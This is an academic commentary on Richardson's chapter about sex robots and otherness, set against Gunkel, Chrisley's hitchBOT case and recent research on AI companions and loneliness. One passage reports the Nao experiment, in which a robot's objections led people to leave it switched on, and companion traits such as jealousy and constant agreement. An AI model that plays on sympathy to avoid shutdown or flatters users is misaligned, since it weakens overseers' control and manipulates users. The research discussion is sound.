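Critics of Richardson's campaign against sex robots say its aim is unclear, because she sometimes seems to want a ban and sometimes only reflection, and a ban needs far stronger reasons. They also consider her account of sex work selective. They cite research which found that a minority of clients commit violence, and that regular clients and sex workers may respect each other. Even if her account were accurate, they argue, it would show little about sex robots, because other builders need not follow Levy's model and a regulator could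 require every sex robot to signal consent. They add that nobody proposes to ban massage, although a client may ignore the therapist's feelings.

The massage example is less persuasive than the rest. Richardson could answer that a massage is supposed to help the client's back, whereas sex is supposed to involve two people, so ignoring one of them spoils sex in a way that it doesn't spoil a massage. The complaint about the campaign's aim and the point about other designs are both fair. Hancock (2020), in *Should society accept sex robots?*, objects in particular to the campaign's claims that sex workers and sex robots are similar. Richardson's defence is that Levy made the comparison and she only followed it, but she has gone on using it.

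*In defence of sex machines* (The Conversation, 2015) argues against a ban on sex robots but agrees with Richardson that a discussion of gender and sex in robotics is long overdue. By 2022, when Richardson spoke at the Oxford Internet Institute, she had renamed her organization the Campaign Against Porn Robots.

### If relationships make persons, why not machines?

David Gunkel, in the chapter before Richardson's, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from a similar starting point. Philosophers usually decide which property gives a being moral standing, such as reason or the capacity to suffer, and then check whether the being has it. Gunkel calls this the "default setting" and objects that people disagree about which property matters and how to define it, and that nobody can look inside another mind to check for it.

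Gunkel proposes to begin with the relationship instead. He discusses the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, who held that another being makes a claim on us before we know what it is. A person who hears a cry in the dark responds first and finds out afterwards who or what made it. On this approach, a robot's standing depends on how people meet and respond to it, and no theory can rule out that standing in advance.

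Richardson had already answered an earlier version of this argument in *Sex Robot Matters*. Gunkel had presented machines as the next in a line of excluded others, after women and people of colour, though he thought their case would also require rethinking moral standing from the beginning. She replied that this sequence repeats the slave-owner's mistake. Women and slaves were always persons whom others treated as things by force, not things that society later promoted to persons. Putting a machine next in line suggests that personhood is a status the powerful hand out, and she fears that this makes personhood easier to take away.

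This is Richardson's best argument, and it shows that she thinks a relationship needs two parties who respond, while Gunkel thinks it needs only one. Strathern's example of pigs in Mount Hagen suggests that Richardson is partly right, since a pig there is the product of many relationships and that alone doesn't make it a person. But Strathern also thought that things in a gift economy can take the social form of persons, which is closer to Gunkel's view than Richardson would like.

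Another difficulty with Gunkel's approach is that the people in the relationship decide what the robot is owed, so a charming robot will have more standing than a plain one that works the same way. Sætra, in a 2021 paper on C4eJournal's list, argues that relational accounts of robot rights still put human values and perspectives first, which their supporters hoped to avoid.

Haraway's work suggests a compromise. If the boundaries between humans, animals and machines are not fixed, moral standing might come in degrees. The law already treats animals this way, since a farmer owns a cow but may not torture it. But the law forbids torture because the cow can suffer. Degrees of standing for machines would need a comparable basis, which would bring back the question about a machine's properties that Gunkel wanted to avoid.

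Mark Kingwell addresses that question directly in chapter 17, "Do Sentient AIs Have Rights? If So, What Kind?" The index also lists his pages on otherness under fear. Those pages mention the Armenians, the Rwandans, *Frankenstein*, *Blade Runner* and what the index calls "weird-nearness". Kingwell appears to argue that the other frightens us because it is almost like us, and that people have responded to this fear with violence against both their neighbours and their inventions.

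Kingwell and Richardson both draw on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Kingwell's chapter opens with John Humphrey, the Canadian lawyer who wrote its first draft, and Richardson quotes its first article to argue against robot rights. Kingwell's index entries also include "wholly owned property" and "sex slaves", so his subject overlaps somewhat with hers. But he asks about machines that can feel, in which case the owned machine would be the victim, whereas the victims Richardson discusses are always human. If a machine turned out to be sentient, her argument from mutual relationships would need to be reconsidered, while Kingwell's question already allows for that possibility.

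### The destruction of hitchBOT

In 2014 two communication researchers, David Harris Smith and Frauke Zeller, sent a talking robot called hitchBOT across Canada. It had a bucket for a body and foam pool noodles for limbs. It could not walk, so it depended on drivers to pick it up. It crossed the country safely and later toured Germany. In the summer of 2015 it set off from Massachusetts for San Francisco, and two weeks later somebody in Philadelphia tore off its arms and head.

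Ron Chrisley (2020) discusses the case in chapter 24, *A human-centered approach to AI ethics*. He holds that robots have cognitive states, meaning that they process information about the world, but no welfare, so nothing can go well or badly for them. He still allows that violence towards a robot can be wrong, but the reasons must concern people, such as the researchers who lost their work, the strangers who had looked after the robot, or the attacker, whose character the attack affected.

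Judging by his approach, Gunkel would probably start with the drivers who gave hitchBOT a seat and took it sightseeing. They treated it as a fellow traveller, and for Gunkel its moral standing begins with that response, so the attacker may have wronged the robot as well as its friends. But the attacker also had a relationship with hitchBOT, and treated it as rubbish. Gunkel needs a reason to prefer the drivers' response, and it is hard to find one without appealing to what hitchBOT itself was.

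Richardson's view of the attack on hitchBOT must also be inferred, since the index lists the robot only for Chrisley's chapter. She would surely deny that anyone had wronged the robot. She would probably agree with Chrisley that the attack was an offence against people, but she might not accept all his reasons. In *Sex Robot Matters* she criticizes the idea that protecting humanlike robots will teach people empathy, arguing that it confuses them about what a machine is.

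Yet her case against sex robots depends on a similar idea, that what people do with a machine affects how they treat each other. If using a sex robot can weaken empathy, then looking after a hitchhiking robot might strengthen it, and smashing one might do harm. She could reply that the two robots are modelled on different human practices, one on prostitution and the other on kindness to strangers. That would be consistent, but it would give her a reason to regret the attack on hitchBOT that is separate from the damage to property.

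## How the chapter has been cited and what later work says

As of December 2026, searches for the title of Richardson's chapter found no work that cites it. The searches covered the open web, a large preprint server and PubMed, an index of medical research. Such searches miss many books and articles behind paywalls, so a full citation index such as Scopus might list some citations.

According to the contents list on the handbook's companion site, C4E Journal, Angela Daly and colleagues cited Chinmayi Arun's chapter on the Global South in 2019, before the handbook came out. The site links to a draft of Arun's chapter, but it lists neither a draft nor a citing work for Richardson's. A lack of citations is weak evidence about the chapter's quality, because scholars cite what they can access, and a chapter in a 900-page handbook is hard to access without a university library.

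Cearns's encyclopedia entry of August 2026 covers much of the same ground as the chapter and draws on many of the same writers, including Suchman, Forsythe, Cave, Haraway and Strathern. Its reference list has nothing by Richardson, so Cearns seems to have found these writers independently of her work. The writers Richardson chose are still useful six years later. Cearns, for example, applies Strathern's idea of the person to a new subject, "griefbots", which are chatbots that imitate a dead person. Their makers hope to recover the person's essential self, but they build the bots from messages and other traces that the person left in dealings with other people.

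### The writings people do cite

Richardson's other work is easier to find in reference lists. *The Short Anthropological Guide to the Study of Ethical AI* (2020) cites her 2010 article "Disabling as Mimesis and Alterity", on the making of humanoid robots at MIT. "Alterity" is another word for otherness, so she was writing about the subject at least ten years before the chapter. The guide came out in October 2020, three months after the handbook, and was probably written too early to use it.

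Anthropologists who study robots in Japan also cite her. One cites her alongside Jennifer Robertson for the observation that people in Japan seem to accept robots easily, a generalization that Gygi attacks.

The clearest comparison is *Imag(in)ing Human–Robot Relationships* (2024), a chapter in the *Cambridge Companion to Religion and Artificial Intelligence*. It cites Richardson's article on Buber and, from the Oxford handbook, Judith Donath's chapter on relationships with artificial entities, but it doesn't cite Richardson's chapter.

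The Cambridge chapter's argument is still close to Richardson's. When a robot seems to have feelings and intentions, people come to expect a partner, but present-day robots disappoint them because the robots are "largely reducible to the self or user". Someone who confides in one mostly gets back a version of what they told it. The chapter then looks for other ways of picturing relationships with robots, which Richardson is less inclined to do.

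Her 2015 position paper for the campaign seems to have drawn the most argument. Danaher, Earp and Sandberg reconstructed its reasoning in order to reject it, which is much closer engagement than a line in a reference list. The chapter is less likely to provoke such replies because it discusses what anthropology has to offer, whereas the position paper calls on people to stop making sex robots.

The philosopher Fabio Tollon reviewed the 44-chapter handbook for the journal *Prometheus*. The bookseller Schweitzer Online quotes a passage that praises the editors but names no individual chapter. Tollon thought that anything written about the ethics of AI was likely to be out of date by the time it appeared, but he expected this volume to remain relevant. Richardson's chapter is a good test of that prediction because many of the machines people now turn to for company have no body.

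### From robots to chatbots

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) reports that Replika, Character.AI and the Chinese service XiaoIce each have millions of users. It also cites a 2025 estimate by Common Sense Media, which studies children's use of media, that 52 per cent of American teenagers talk to an AI companion at least a few times a month. Richardson wrote mainly about robots, but her objection that there is no person there applies just as well to chatbots.

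The philosopher of technology Don Ihde had already used the term "quasi-other" for a technology that holds people's attention as if it had a life of its own, such as a spinning top or a sports car. He observed that people usually look through a technology, as with spectacles, read it, as with a thermometer, or leave it running in the background.

In 2019 Hidekazu Kanemitsu argued that this term was too weak for social robots such as Paro, a furry robot seal, because they change what people do and feel. He proposed "another-other" instead. Others have since extended the idea to chatbots, arguing that conversation matters more than a body, so a chatbot on a phone may seem more like someone than Paro does. This line of work discusses Levy and Gunkel but not Richardson.

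The evidence for it is mostly what users have told journalists. A man known as Davecat considers himself married to a RealDoll, a sex doll that can have a robotic head and conversational software. In February 2023 the company behind Replika blocked erotic conversations, and many users grieved as they would after a break-up. The company later restored the old version for existing users. Such interviews are good evidence that some people experience a chatbot as someone they can lose, but not of how common this is, because journalists look for striking cases. They also don't show that these people see less of their friends, and one of the men who grieved had a human wife who had approved of the chatbot.

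The Replika episode also supports Richardson's point about property. Because the company owned the "partners", it was able to change the behaviour of a great many of them at once. A human partner may also change, but not through a third party's software update.

In a 2014 experiment, Suleman Shahid and colleagues found that children liked playing a game with a robot more than playing alone, but liked playing with another child most. This is modest evidence against the idea that people will prefer machines to other people, since the study covers only a game and an early robot, and a child with no friend to play with can't choose a friend over a robot.

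### What kind of other is an AI?

In *Artificial intelligence and the future of otherness* (2025), Fernandez-Borsot asks what kind of other an AI can be for a human, and answers that such AIs are serviceable, commodified, surveillant, authoritative, "techno-standardized" and without interiority. Roughly, this means they exist to serve, are sold as products, gather data about their users, tend to receive deference, are built to a common pattern and have no inner life. The abstract doesn't mention Richardson, but two of the six features, being a commodity and lacking an inner life, match her reasons for saying a robot cannot be a party to a relationship.

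Surveillance is the feature of companion apps that Richardson's argument most needs. A lonely person who confides in a friend expects the friend to keep it private, but someone who confides in a companion app may also be confiding in the company that runs it. This objection doesn't depend on Buber or on any theory of persons, because it would hold even if the machine were good company.

Fernandez-Borsot considers three possible futures, confusion, degradation and transformation, and finds only the last ethically acceptable. Transformation would require society to create a new category, the "analytical other", with its own status and a list of roles it may fill. The paper is conceptual and concerns a hypothetical mass use of such machines, so it isn't evidence that machines displace human relationships. Its remedy also differs from Richardson's, since she wants to reserve the standing of an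 other for beings who can respond as persons, while Fernandez-Borsot would give machines a limited version of it.

Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology, doubts that the right question is whether a robot is a tool or an "other". According to C4eJournal's summary of his 2021 article on social robots, he recommends looking at the particular setting in which people use a robot and what they take it to mean, which is close to what an ethnographer does.

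Cearns's research on people with AI partners is an example. Users often describe "training" their partner, and also report changes in their own attachments and ways of communicating. Cearns compares this to Haraway's account of how dogs and humans have shaped each other. The comparison shows that users and their AI partners influence each other, but Richardson also asks that each be able to care what happens to the other.

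### Harms from AI companions

Knox and colleagues offer the most detailed recent account of how AI companions might do harm. Their paper is also conceptual. They list traits that a companion may have, such as jealousy or constant agreement, and link each to possible causes and harms. Most of these links are hypotheses for other researchers to test.

They count something as a harm only if people are worse off than they would have been without the companion, or with a more responsibly designed one. Richardson tends to use a much higher standard, comparing a machine with a loving human relationship. A widower who talks to a chatbot every evening may be worse off than if he had remarried, but better off than if he had watched television. The chatbot falls short of Richardson's standard, even though it may have done him no harm by theirs. Their standard is better for deciding whether to take the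 chatbot away, but hers is better for deciding whether a society that gives widowers chatbots is doing enough for them.

Several of the traits closely match Richardson's concerns. A companion that tolerates abuse, or that its user can dismiss, reset or edit at will, might teach the user to expect the same of people. This concern resembles her objection to one-sided relationships but doesn't involve commercial sex. Knox and colleagues don't cite her, though they name Bryson, Sherry Turkle and Robert Sparrow among the scholars who doubt that anyone should develop AI companions at all.

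They also discuss how machines attract sympathy. One Replika user wrote online that the chatbot was "an AI, a program", but worried about what would happen to it if the conversations stopped. Richardson fears that people will become confused about what a machine is, but this user became attached without being confused. A 2025 California law requires companion chatbots to disclose that they are not human. Such reminders may help children, but this user already knew the chatbot was a program.

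In a 2018 experiment, Aike Horstmann and colleagues asked people to switch off a small humanoid robot called Nao. Participants left it on more often when it objected, and often cited compassion as a reason. Knox and colleagues worry that such feelings could stop people from shutting down a dangerous system and might divert care from humans and animals. Richardson has a similar worry about robot rights. Horstmann's experiment shows that a machine can trigger compassion, but it didn't measure whether participants then felt less compassion for people.

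The two accounts differ most over design. If the problem is that companions act jealous and needy, a company can remove those traits, and Knox and colleagues suggest a companion that encourages its user to go out and see friends. Richardson's objection would still apply to a friendlier companion, because it would still be a product. Knox and colleagues also raise the possibility, which Richardson leaves out, that companions might one day offer healthier relationships than people do. People might then leave each other for machines because the machines were good at relationships. Richardson assumes that substitutes will disappoint, so her argument has little force for someone who is satisfied with one.

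### Whether companions replace people

There are fewer measured results, and they are mixed. Knox and colleagues report a 2024 study in which Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person did. Feeling heard explained part of the effect. This weakens Richardson's claim that machines cannot supply what lonely people lack, at least if what they lack is a feeling.

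Cathy Fang and colleagues followed chatbot users for four weeks in 2025. Those who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it, and socialized less with other people. The last finding is the closest here to a direct measure of displacement. But the researchers randomly assigned the kind of chatbot and conversation, not how long people used it, so heavy use may have made people lonely or lonely people may have used it more.

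Richardson's view is compatible with loneliness leading to chatbot use or chatbot use leading to loneliness. On her website, she calls these technologies "the result of relational violence", and writes that many people "are opting out of relationships". In her account, the damage to relationships precedes the machines, so she would expect lonely people to be the heaviest users. This makes her view harder to test than the claim that chatbots cause loneliness. Evidence that chatbots relieved loneliness for years and left people's friendships intact would count against it, but a four-week study is too short to show that.

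A small study from 2022 comes closest to Richardson's vocabulary. Tianling Xie and Iryna Pentina questioned 14 Replika users and found that they treated the chatbot as a "safe haven" and a "secure base", attachment theory's terms for what a child gets from a parent. Some used it in place of earlier attachment figures, or in addition to them. The sample is too small to show how often each happens, which matters because only replacing those figures is displacement.

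The same question arises for ElliQ, a tabletop robot for people over 60 that helps them exchange messages and video calls with their families. The robot adds to a grandmother's relationships if she talks to her grandchildren more often because of it, but replaces part of them if her family visits less because she now has company. To find out which is happening, researchers would have to count the visits as well as ask her whether she feels lonely.
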